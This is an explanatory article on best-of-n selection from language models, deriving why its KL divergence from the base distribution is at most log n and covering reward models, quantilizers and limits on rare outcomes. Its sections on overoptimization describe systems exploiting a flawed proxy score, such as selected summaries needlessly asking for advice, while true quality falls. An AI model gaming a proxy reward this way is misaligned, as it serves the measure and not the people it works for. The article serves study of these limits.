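# Best-of-n selection and the log n bound on divergence from the base distribution

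## What does picking the best of n samples do, and how is the change measured?

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a random process by drawing n candidates, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. It is also called reranking or rejection sampling. Developers use it with language models, which write text by choosing one word fragment after another partly at random, to answer questions and to produce training data. Selection doesn't change the random process, but it does change the distribution of final results. Measured by KL divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, this change is never more than the natural logarithm of n, whatever the process or scoring method.

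Suppose a person asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model writes four answers, which differ because it makes new random choices each time. A second program, the reward model, takes the question and each answer and returns a score. If the scores are 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, best-of-4 selection gives the person only the second answer, which scored highest.

The four answers came from the *base distribution*, which supplies the candidates before any selection. Here it consists of every answer the model could write to that question, each with its probability. Many papers call it the "reference policy" or "initial policy". The number the reward model assigns is the *proxy score*, the measurable quantity used to choose which candidate to keep. The *true reward* is the quality the developer actually wants, which here is a correct and clear explanation of the sky.

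The scores can come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, as in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). Paid labelers read a Reddit post with two short summaries and marked the better one. The model was trained so that the difference between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler picks the first over the second. On that scale, the gap of 0.3 between the two best sky answers corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that a human judge would prefer the higher-scoring one, and the gap of 1.5 between the best and the worst corresponds to 82%.

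These predictions have systematic errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. About two-thirds of the time, the smaller model scored a human-written summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The larger model usually scored the original higher. Picking the best of many summaries by the smaller model's score would therefore select many that needlessly ask for advice. If a developer raises the proxy score far enough, the true reward can begin to fall, a stage called *overoptimization*.

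Measuring true reward requires human judges, who are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on its labels. In work of this kind, the large model's score is called the "gold reward".

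### Measuring the shift

After selection some answers are likelier than before and others rarer. An outcome's *density ratio* is the number of times likelier it is after selection than before. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(y) × log( new(y) / base(y) )

The sum is over every possible outcome y. The result is in *nats* with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

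For example, suppose the base distribution is a fair coin and the new distribution is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

| Outcome | Base | New | Density ratio | Log of ratio | New × log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.304 |
| Tails | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.173 |

The last column adds up to 0.131 nats, or 0.189 bits. If someone flips the biased coin to test whether it is fair, each flip adds an average of 0.131 to the log of the odds against fairness, so it takes about 23 flips to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the two distributions were identical, the divergence would be zero and the flips would provide no evidence against fairness.

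The divergence depends on direction. Going from the 75/25 coin back to the fair one, it is 0.144 nats, because the average is now taken over a different distribution. Throughout the literature on selection, the new distribution comes first and the average is taken over it.

The 75/25 coin is the result of best-of-2 selection on a fair coin. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a fair coin as an example, with heads as the desirable outcome. Best-of-2 flips the coin twice and keeps heads if either flip shows heads. The result is tails only when both flips are tails, which happens one time in four, so the new distribution has a divergence of 0.131 nats from the base distribution. For a language model, the divergence is calculated separately for each question, since each has its own base distribution of answers, and researchers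 then average over questions.

### How KL became the measure of optimization

In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test how far an automatic score could be trusted. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a language model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge its quality. They did this for three reward models and for ROUGE, an older score that counts the overlap in wording with a human-written summary. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a much lower level. An advantage of this test is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or stretching one end of the scale, doesn't change which summary wins, so the same test works for scorers with quite different scales.

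The project's main method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters over many steps to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This was hard to compare with best-of-n, because best-of-n has only one setting, n, while reinforcement learning has others, such as the length of training and the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. In a footnote, Stiennon and colleagues proposed using KL divergence from the starting model as a distance for both methods. They found that when the two methods had the same average proxy score, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence.

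Training already included a KL penalty, which subtracted a multiple of the log density ratio from each summary's score, partly to keep the model from writing summaries unlike anything the reward model was trained on. A reward model learns from examples near the base distribution, so its scores are less trustworthy farther from it. This is a large part of why distance from the base distribution seemed the right thing to measure.

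A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied both methods to a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model without selection 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues thought that best-of-64 might have done better because the model can visit many more websites in 64 tries, and the choice is made after all the answers are finished.

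Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao stated the idea in general form in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an April 2022 post for OpenAI. Goodhart's law is a maxim from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." To measure this effect, Hilton and Gao separated two quantities. The average true reward under the new distribution measures how well the optimization has gone, and the KL divergence from the base distribution measures how much optimization there has been.

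The simplest case suggests why divergence is a plausible measure of optimization. We fix a set of acceptable answers, draw from the base distribution until an answer falls in the set, and keep that answer. Answers outside the set now have probability zero, and the probability of each answer inside is divided by the set's original probability. The log of the density ratio is therefore the same for every answer that can still occur, so its average, the divergence, is minus the log of the set's original probability. If the set held a quarter of the probability, each answer in it becomes four times as likely, and the divergence is log 4, about 1.39 nats or exactly 2 bits. If the set held a thousandth, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

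The divergence therefore depends on how selective the procedure is. Each halving of the acceptable set adds one bit, regardless of the answers' subject or the scale of the scores. Best-of-n resembles this procedure with the top 1/n of answers as the acceptable set, which suggests a divergence of about log n. Hilton and Gao call that estimate roughly correct and give log n − (n−1)/n as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues later showed that this formula is an upper bound.

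The other quantity, average true reward, also takes little compute to estimate for best-of-n. The WebGPT paper describes a method that uses samples much more efficiently than running best-of-4 hundreds of times and averaging the results. To estimate best-of-4, one can draw six answers and rank them by proxy score. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six. The top-ranked answer has the highest proxy score in 10 of those groups, the second in 4, the third in 1, and the bottom three in none. Weighting the true rewards of the top three by 10, 4 and 1 and dividing the total by 15 gives the estimate. The same six answers can also be used to estimate best-of-2 or best-of-3. A researcher can therefore plot true reward against divergence in nats without training anything.

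Researchers then began to speak of a *KL budget*, the amount of divergence from the base distribution that a method may use, or is observed to use. Hilton and Gao reported that reinforcement learning on summaries typically reached around 10 nats before the true reward started to drop. They warned that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues soon explained why. A change to a model that has nothing to do with the reward still increases KL, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal with very little KL. KL gives orderly curves for a single method, but it is much less useful for comparing methods.

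### Best-of-n in current post-training

Best-of-n has stayed in use longer than GPT-3 and its relatives. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls it "a widely used inference-time method", meaning that it is applied when a finished model answers questions. It requires no training, but the base model must already write good answers occasionally, because selection can only keep an answer that was among the draws.

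Best-of-n selection takes n times the computing of a single sample and adds delay, because the choice has to wait until every candidate is complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules the method out for a live voice system because the system has to start speaking before the answer is finished. The developers instead moved the selection into post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text. They took the model's weakest turns in real dialogues, sampled alternatives, and trained the model to favor the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest.

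Training models on best-of-n outputs has become common. Meta trained Llama 2 on best-of-n winners in 2023. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemma models to imitate their own best-of-n distribution, so that a single sample would be as good as the best of n. Developers can repeat this process, using the imitating model's distribution as the base for the next round. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on models that operate a web browser, calls the simpler method of training only on the top-scoring outputs "widely adopted".

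Some recent work instead keeps the selection at inference and trains the model to suit it. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that ordinary post-training raises the expected score of a single answer, although the user may be getting the best of many. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), training for best-of-n selection teaches the model to mix its strongest answers with more varied ones, and to do so more as n grows. Developers also use best-of-n selection to build the comparisons that train reward models, a practice that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes.

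### Whole models as candidates

The candidates can also be entire models. One *recipe*, the fixed data, code and settings for training, can produce many models because each run can use a different *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial parameter values and the order of the training data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that such models differ in which jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) work on them. A single run can also leave dozens of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

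Developers routinely choose among training seeds and checkpoints. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which describes a small Turkish decision model, ran every recipe with three seeds and chose both seeds and checkpoints by their results on 255 questions kept separate from the final test. *Paritok-4B* (2026), which describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read, saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and compared the last five. The checkpoint from step 2,200 had marginally the best overall numbers, but the one from step 2,000 was released because it alone passed all four trials on real work.

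In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before it released Llama 4, and they call testing many variants and publishing only the top one a "best-of-N strategy". To see what selection alone could do, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

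When a developer trains several models and ships the one that scores best on an evaluation, the selection has the same form as the example of the four answers about the sky, with n candidates, a proxy score and a winner. For 27 candidates, log n is 3.3 nats. But this figure does not clearly measure how strongly the developer optimized against the test. The base distribution would have to cover the models that a recipe might produce, and nobody can write that distribution down. Variants that a team tunes one after another are also hardly independent draws from it.

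## Why is the divergence at most log n?

The bound comes from a counting argument that doesn't require an explicit formula for the base distribution. The selected answer can have a given property, such as containing a phone number, only if at least one of the n candidates has it. The chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single candidate, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. If the base model puts a phone number in one answer out of a thousand, best-of-4 selection will return such an answer at most four times in a thousand, however much a phone number raises the score.

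The property can be as narrow as being one particular answer, word for word, so selection makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Every density ratio is therefore at most n, and every log ratio is at most log n. The KL divergence is an average of these log ratios, so it is also at most log n.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds for any selection rule. The rule may use a reward model, a person's preferences or the true reward, and it may compare the candidates with one another.

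The candidates do not have to be independent either. A model might read its first answer before writing the second, so that the two resemble each other. The bound then compares the selected candidate with one picked at random from the same pool of n. The probability that the random pick is a given answer is the average of the n candidates' separate chances of being that answer. For the selected candidate, the probability is at most the sum of those chances, which is n times the average. If each candidate, taken alone, follows the base distribution, so does the random pick. If the candidates' distributions differ, for instance because later candidates tend to be better, the bound holds relative to the average of those distributions.

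Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the blind pick slightly differently, in a proof about reward models that needs a rule within a given KL budget. Their rule draws s answers at random from a ranked set and keeps the highest-ranked. They compare it with a rule that draws the same s answers and picks one blindly. Given the s answers, the blind rule picks each with probability 1/s, while the first rule picks the top one with probability 1, so the density ratio is s and the divergence is log s. Discarding the other s − 1 answers cannot increase the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality. The divergence between the final answers is therefore at most log s, however good or bad the ranking is.

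A rule that chooses partly at random moves the distribution less. Aouad and colleagues use one when the limit on divergence is below log 2, because the log n bound is then too large even for n = 2. They draw two answers and choose the higher-ranked one with probability somewhat above one half. If that probability is 75%, the divergence is at most 0.131 nats, which is the divergence of a 75/25 coin from a fair one.

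*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a general version called soft best-of-n, in which each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the score counts. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, which gives back the base distribution. As β grows without limit, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With β = 1, the four answers about the sky, which scored 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, would win 19%, 41%, 9% and 31% of the time. The divergence from a uniformly random pick among those four is 0.13 nats, compared with log 4, or 1.39 nats, for always taking the best.

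For a given pool, this divergence is log n minus the entropy of the winning chances, which measures how evenly they are spread. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the final output's divergence from the base distribution is no larger than the average of that quantity over many pools. A developer can therefore get an upper bound from the scores alone, without knowing any answer's probability. In their simulations, averaging over 16 pools gave a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 came very close to the true average.

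Phan and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed β, the divergence of soft best-of-n from the base distribution never exceeds the limit it approaches as n grows. In an example with eight possible outputs, that limit was small when the high-scoring outputs were already common and much larger when they were rare. An earlier bound by Aminian and colleagues depends only on n, β and the range of the scores. If β times the range is 2, their bound for 64 candidates is 1.90 nats, less than half of log 64.

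The divergence can also reach log n exactly. Suppose a player ranks the 52 cards of a deck with the ace of spades on top, looks through the whole deck and keeps the best card. The player always gets the ace of spades, which a blind pick would produce one time in 52, so the divergence is log 52, or 3.95 nats. This happens whenever the pool contains the same n items every time and the same item always wins. If the player instead draws one card at a time, putting it back and reshuffling after each of 52 draws, and keeps the best card seen, the ace of spades turns up in only 64% of attempts and the divergence falls to 2.93 nats.

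### The exact value for independent draws

Each answer sampled from a language model is an independent draw from the same distribution, so when n is large, the largest divergence that selection can cause is almost one nat below log n.

To derive the figure, we replace each answer by its rank u, the probability that a random answer from the base distribution scores lower. If scores never tie, the rank of a single random answer is uniform between 0 and 1, so the base density is 1 at every rank. The best of n independent draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n. The derivative of u^n, n·u^(n−1), is the density of the winner's rank. Because the base density is 1, it is also the density ratio.

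Under best-of-4, for instance, the best answers are four times as likely as under the base distribution, an answer of median quality is half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile is a sixteenth as likely. Only answers above the 63rd percentile become more likely.

The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, with the winner's own density as the weight:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × log( n·u^(n−1) ) du

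= log n + (n−1) × ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) × log u du

= log n − (n−1)/n

The second line splits the logarithm of the product into log n and (n−1) log u. The first term contributes exactly log n because the density integrates to 1. The remaining integral is the average of log u for the winner. Its integrand has antiderivative u^n log u − u^n/n, so the integral from 0 to 1 is −1/n.

The term (n−1)/n is subtracted from log n because best-of-n doesn't always find an answer in the top 1/n. For large n, it does so about 63% of the time. A rule that accepted only answers from the top 1/n would have the full divergence of log n.

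| Candidates (n) | log n, in nats | Exact value without ties, in nats | Exact value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.40 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 14.43 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds only 2.3 nats. The last row comes from a 2022 OpenAI post by Hilton and Gao, who estimated that best-of-n would need an n of roughly 60,000 to reach 10 nats, the point at which reinforcement learning on summaries began to lose true reward. They concluded that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization.

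The logarithm also means that if the divergence budget is proportional to the length of the text, the matching n grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, allow δ′ nats for each word fragment of an answer. The budget for m fragments is then m × δ′, and the matching n is e^(m × δ′). At 0.05 nats per fragment, n is about 148 for an answer of 100 fragments and about 22,000 for one of 200.

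The figure in the third column is an upper bound on the divergence for any selection rule, as long as the draws are independent. An event with base probability p appears among n independent draws with probability 1 − (1−p)^n. A rule can only select from what was drawn, so it can't select the event with a higher probability than that. Best-of-n reaches this limit for every top slice of its ranking at once, such as the top tenth or the top hundredth. No other rule can concentrate the distribution further, so none can produce a larger divergence.

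### Repeated answers and the correction to the formula

For several years, papers gave log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and they list six papers that called it exact, including the 2020 summarization project and the scaling-law work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. OpenAI's post had given the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model can't strictly meet this condition, because there are finitely many answers of a given length and some of them must have positive probability.

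A fair coin with heads as the preferred outcome is a simple counterexample. Best-of-n returns tails with probability 1/2^n, so the divergence rises from 0.13 nats at n = 2 to 0.46 at n = 4 and 0.69 at n = 10. It never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, because heads has probability 1/2 before selection and selection can at most double that. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

The general proof uses the same ranks as before. An answer with base probability p takes up a stretch of length p on the line from 0 to 1. Heads, for example, takes up everything from 0.5 to 1. The formula treats each point in that stretch as a separate outcome, with a density ratio that rises toward the top end. But all these points are the same answer, which has a single ratio equal to the average over the stretch. The divergence is the average of x log x, where x is the ratio. Because that curve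 bends upward, replacing varying values of x with their average can only lower the result. Each answer with positive probability therefore makes the divergence smaller than the formula gives.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the true divergence is below the formula by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the largest probability that the base model gives to any single answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the gap is at most about 0.0002 nats for n = 10 and 0.008 for n = 64, so the formula is nearly exact. For n = 1,000 the bound on the gap is about 2 nats, a third of the formula's 5.91, so it no longer guarantees that the formula is accurate.

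A sharper version of the bound replaces δ with the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. The gap is then at most four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n candidates. The formula is nearly right when the candidates are all different, as they usually are for an essay or a long explanation, but it can be far too high when the model keeps giving the same short reply.

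The divergence also has a ceiling that doesn't depend on n. If the best possible answer has base probability ε, selection can multiply its probability by at most 1/ε, and it multiplies the probability of every other answer by less. The divergence therefore never exceeds log(1/ε). Once n is much larger than 1/ε, further draws barely increase the divergence, while the log n bound keeps rising.

### Estimating the real divergence

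Computing the exact divergence would require ranking everything the model might write. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only the winner's probability under the base model, which a developer who runs the model can look up. They treat the winner as the best possible answer, with its own interval at the top of the rank line, and treat everything below it as continuous. They then average the result over many draws. If a model answers "Paris" 80% of the time and that answer wins a best-of-16 selection, the result for that draw is 0.22 nats, while the formula gives 1.84.

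The estimate always falls between zero and the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

They first tested the estimate on uniform distributions over 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 outcomes. The true divergence stayed close to the formula until n approached the number of outcomes, then flattened out, and the estimate followed it closely throughout. They also tested harder cases, including one with five outcomes in which the best had a probability of only one in 10,000. There the true divergence leveled off early, then rose again once n was around 10,000 and the draws began to include the best outcome. The estimate still followed the true divergence on average, but individual estimates can vary widely in such cases because they depend on whether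 the pool happened to include a rare outcome.

The experiments on real prompts used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and scored answers by their probability under the model or by how short they were. For prompts with few plausible replies, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already gave a value well above the estimated divergence at n = 20.

The correction favors best-of-n in published comparisons, because papers that plotted its gains against the formula overstated its divergence. Its true curves are at least as good as the published ones.

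The bound also applies to only one round of selection. In *blockwise* best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is then at most the formula's value times the expected number of stretches. For an answer written in ten stretches with four versions of each, the divergence is at most 6.4 nats, ten times the limit for a single best-of-4. The model writes only as much text as four full answers, but selecting at each stretch in effect searches about a million combinations.

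### Continuous outputs and other divergences

Beirami and colleagues assumed a finite set of possible answers, no two of which have the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removes both assumptions with a different proof. Any random score can be written as a nondecreasing function of a random number from a continuous distribution, so picking the highest of n scores amounts to picking the highest of n such numbers. These numbers never tie, so the divergence of the highest one's distribution from that of a single draw is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Turning the numbers into scores, and the scores into answers, can merge cases but not separate them, so by the data processing inequality it can't increase the divergence.

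This proof holds for continuous outputs. It also holds when different answers share a score, provided that selection preserves the relative probabilities of answers with the same score. Breaking ties at random does this. The formula is exact if each answer has its own score and the scores have a continuous distribution.

The same proof gives bounds for other measures of the shift. The *Rényi divergences* are a family indexed by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1, and higher orders give more weight to the outcomes with the largest density ratios. For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound at order α is log( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ) / (α−1). As α increases, this approaches log n, the log of the largest possible density ratio. The proof also bounds *total variation*, the largest change in probability that selection can make to any event.

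| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, new from base | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log( n² / (2n−1) ) | 0.83 | 3.47 |
| Rényi divergence, order growing without limit | log n | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| KL divergence, base from new | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |

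The first three rows have similar values at n = 64, so for best-of-n it matters little which one a developer tracks. The choice can matter for other methods, which can keep the average log ratio low while making a few outcomes far more likely. This difference between methods matters most for rare harms, because best-of-n can make any one of them at most n times as frequent.

The fourth row is so large at n = 64 because it averages over the base model's ordinary answers, and selection makes most of those almost impossible. Best-of-64 reduces the probability of a median-quality answer by a factor of more than 10^17.

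### Pass/fail tests and retrying

Many tests only return pass or fail, so all passing candidates tie. Suppose a fraction w of the base distribution passes, and a developer draws n candidates and keeps the first that passes, or any of them if none does. The kept candidate passes with probability 1 − (1−w)^n. Selection changes the proportion of passes to failures but not the distribution within each group. The divergence from the base distribution is therefore the same as the divergence of a coin that lands on "pass" with probability 1 − (1−w)^n from one that does so with probability w.

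| Candidates (n) | Fine-grained score | Half pass | A quarter pass | One in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Ceiling | none | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4.61 |

If a fraction w of candidates pass the test, the divergence can't exceed −log w, however many are drawn. Once the pool almost certainly contains a pass, drawing more candidates changes almost nothing. If nine candidates in ten pass, the ceiling is 0.11 nats, even with a thousand draws. A strict test has a high ceiling, but the divergence approaches it slowly because a small pool usually contains no passing candidate.

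Instead of fixing n in advance, a developer can keep drawing until a candidate passes, which Beirami and colleagues call "rewind-and-repeat". The passing candidates form the acceptable set, so the divergence is exactly −log w. If a quarter of candidates pass, the divergence is 1.39 nats whether a particular run took one try or forty, because divergence is a property of the procedure rather than of a single run. The average number of tries is 1/w, so the divergence is the log of that average.

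The developer may not know w, but Beirami and colleagues show that the number of tries in each run gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence. If a run took M tries, its estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if the first try passed. A run of two tries gives 1, four tries give 1.83 and ten give 2.83. The average over many runs approaches −log w. A single run's estimate is unreliable because, with a pass rate of a quarter for example, one run in four gives zero.

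Retrying until an answer scores high enough takes fewer draws on average than best-of-n, but it improves on the base model less for the same divergence. For example, with a fine-grained score, best-of-10 and retrying until an answer lands in the top quarter both diverge from the base distribution by about 1.4 nats. The best-of-10 winner outscores a fresh answer from the base model 91% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the retried answer. Retrying takes four draws on average, while best-of-10 always takes ten.

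The bound of −log w applies only if the developer takes whichever candidate passes. Picking a favorite from several passing candidates is a second selection, which adds to the divergence. If a quarter of candidates pass and the developer uses a finer score to keep the best of four passes, the divergence can be as high as 1.39 + 0.64 ≈ 2.02 nats. This limit rises with each additional pass the developer compares.

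## What can that divergence do to rare outcomes and to average quality?

Selecting from n independent draws can raise the probability of a rare outcome from p to at most 1 − (1−p)^n, the chance that at least one draw produces it. If a model invents a citation in 1% of its answers, best-of-10 selection returns an answer with an invented citation at most 9.6% of the time, and best-of-100 at most 63% of the time.

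The rate gets that high only if the reward model scores every answer with an invented citation above every answer without one. If the score is independent of whether an answer has an invented citation, the rate stays at 1%. If answers with invented citations always score lowest, best-of-10 returns one only when all ten candidates have invented citations.

### Equal divergence, unequal risk

When p is very small, 1 − (1−p)^n is almost exactly n × p, so best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about one in 10,000. This bound holds because the density ratio never exceeds n. The KL divergence alone gives a much weaker bound.

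Suppose a developer knows only that a new distribution is within log 100, or 4.6 nats, of the base distribution. The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from p to q is to scale up everything inside the event by one factor and scale down everything else by another. The cost in nats is

q × log(q/p) + (1−q) × log((1−q)/(1−p))

A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million to about 38%.

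| Probability before selection | Highest probability under best-of-100 | Highest probability with a KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the best-of-100 limit on its probability a thousandfold. The KL limit falls much more slowly, because the divergence needed for each unit of probability grows only with log(1/p).

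Two methods with equal KL can therefore carry very different risks. Best-of-2 has a divergence of at most 0.19 nats and can at most double the frequency of any event. A model trained by reinforcement learning to the same 0.19 nats could produce an event 2.1% of the time that the base model produces one time in a million. The KL alone does not rule this out, even if nothing in the training makes it likely.

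The factor of n applies to one round of selection. If a developer trains a model to imitate its best-of-100 outputs and then repeats the process, the limit after two rounds is a factor of 10,000, so the one-in-a-million event could reach 1%. Applying best-of-4 separately to each of ten blocks of an output allows a factor of about a million, so the bound no longer limits that event's probability.

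### Quantilizers and expected cost

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal for safer AI on the same limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that she was worried about systems that maximize an incomplete objective, such as a trading system told to make money on the stock market but not to avoid causing a crash. Her alternative, the *quantilizer*, ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. The base distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

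A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of the distribution, so it makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. Taylor showed that its expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, and that a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The proof takes one line, and it works for best-of-n too. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

Σ new(y) × c(y) ≤ n × Σ base(y) × c(y)

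because new(y) is at most n × base(y) for every outcome. If the base model's answers cause two cents of harm on average, the answers from best-of-100 cause at most two dollars. This is true even if nobody has thought of the harm or measured it, and even if a single answer can do enormous damage. A KL limit can't support such a statement, since a tiny shift of probability toward a sufficiently costly outcome raises the expected cost without limit.

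Taylor proved that no rule with the same maximum density ratio achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer and best-of-100 can both multiply an outcome's probability by up to 100, but if scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's picks average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. The quantilizer also has a larger KL divergence from the base distribution, 4.6 nats against 3.6.

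The post *When to use quantilization* explains that a penalty on unusual actions doesn't provide the same protection, because a system that maximizes utility with a penalty based on an action's log probability still tends to settle on a single action. If the objective overlooks a large loss from that action, the system incurs the loss every time. The post also gives cases where quantilizing is the wrong choice. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, the system might as well maximize. If both are unlimited, the only rule with a guarantee is to copy the base distribution.

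All of this depends on a base distribution whose average cost is tolerable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such a distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe, and then asks where a "trusted" distribution is supposed to come from. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

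### The square-root limit on average gain

The KL divergence gives a useful limit on average quality, though not on rare events, if the scores have Gaussian-like (*sub-Gaussian*) tails under the base distribution. A score with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number t, the base average of e^(t × (score − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A normal distribution meets this bound with equality when σ is its standard deviation.

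The derivation starts from any function f of the answer. Multiply each answer's base probability by e^f and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence of the new distribution from this tilted one equals KL(new ‖ base) − E_new[f] + log E_base[e^f], where E means the average under the distribution named. Since no KL divergence is negative,

E_new[f] ≤ KL(new ‖ base) + log E_base[e^f]

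Now let f be t × (score − μ), with t positive. The last term is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

gain in average score ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 × KL)/σ, and there it equals

gain in average score ≤ σ × √(2 × KL)

Raising or lowering the average of a normally distributed score by s standard deviations takes at least s²/2 nats of divergence. That is half a nat for one standard deviation, 2 nats for two, and 4.5 for three. If true reward has Gaussian-like tails, a method that diverges from the base distribution by 2 nats can't lower average true reward by more than two standard deviations, however bad the proxy score is.

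Aouad and colleagues use this argument in their analysis of reward models, and Mroueh proves a version for best-of-n in which log n − (n−1)/n replaces the KL. Mroueh notes that no better algorithm can exceed the limit, but a base distribution with fatter tails can raise it. For sub-gamma distributions, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL, so when the KL is large, gains can grow almost in proportion to it.

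Aouad and colleagues trace the square root to a problem in statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, imagine an analyst who measures the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. The correlation will tend to be smaller in a repeat study, because chance helped make it the largest in the first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

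Russo and Zou prove that the average overstatement is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes the noise in each estimate and I is the *mutual information* between the noise and the choice. Mutual information is a KL divergence. It measures how far, on average, the distribution of the analyst's choice given the data is from its distribution over all the datasets she might have had. If she settles on a gene before seeing the data, I is zero and so is the bias. If she picks the highest of m equally good candidates, I is log m, so for 2,000 genes the bound is 3.9σ. If one gene stands far above the rest, she would pick it with nearly any dataset, so the noise has little influence on her choice and the bias is small.

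The limit is close to what best-of-n actually achieves when scores are normally distributed:

| Candidates (n) | Average score of the winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Limit from the exact KL | Limit from log n |
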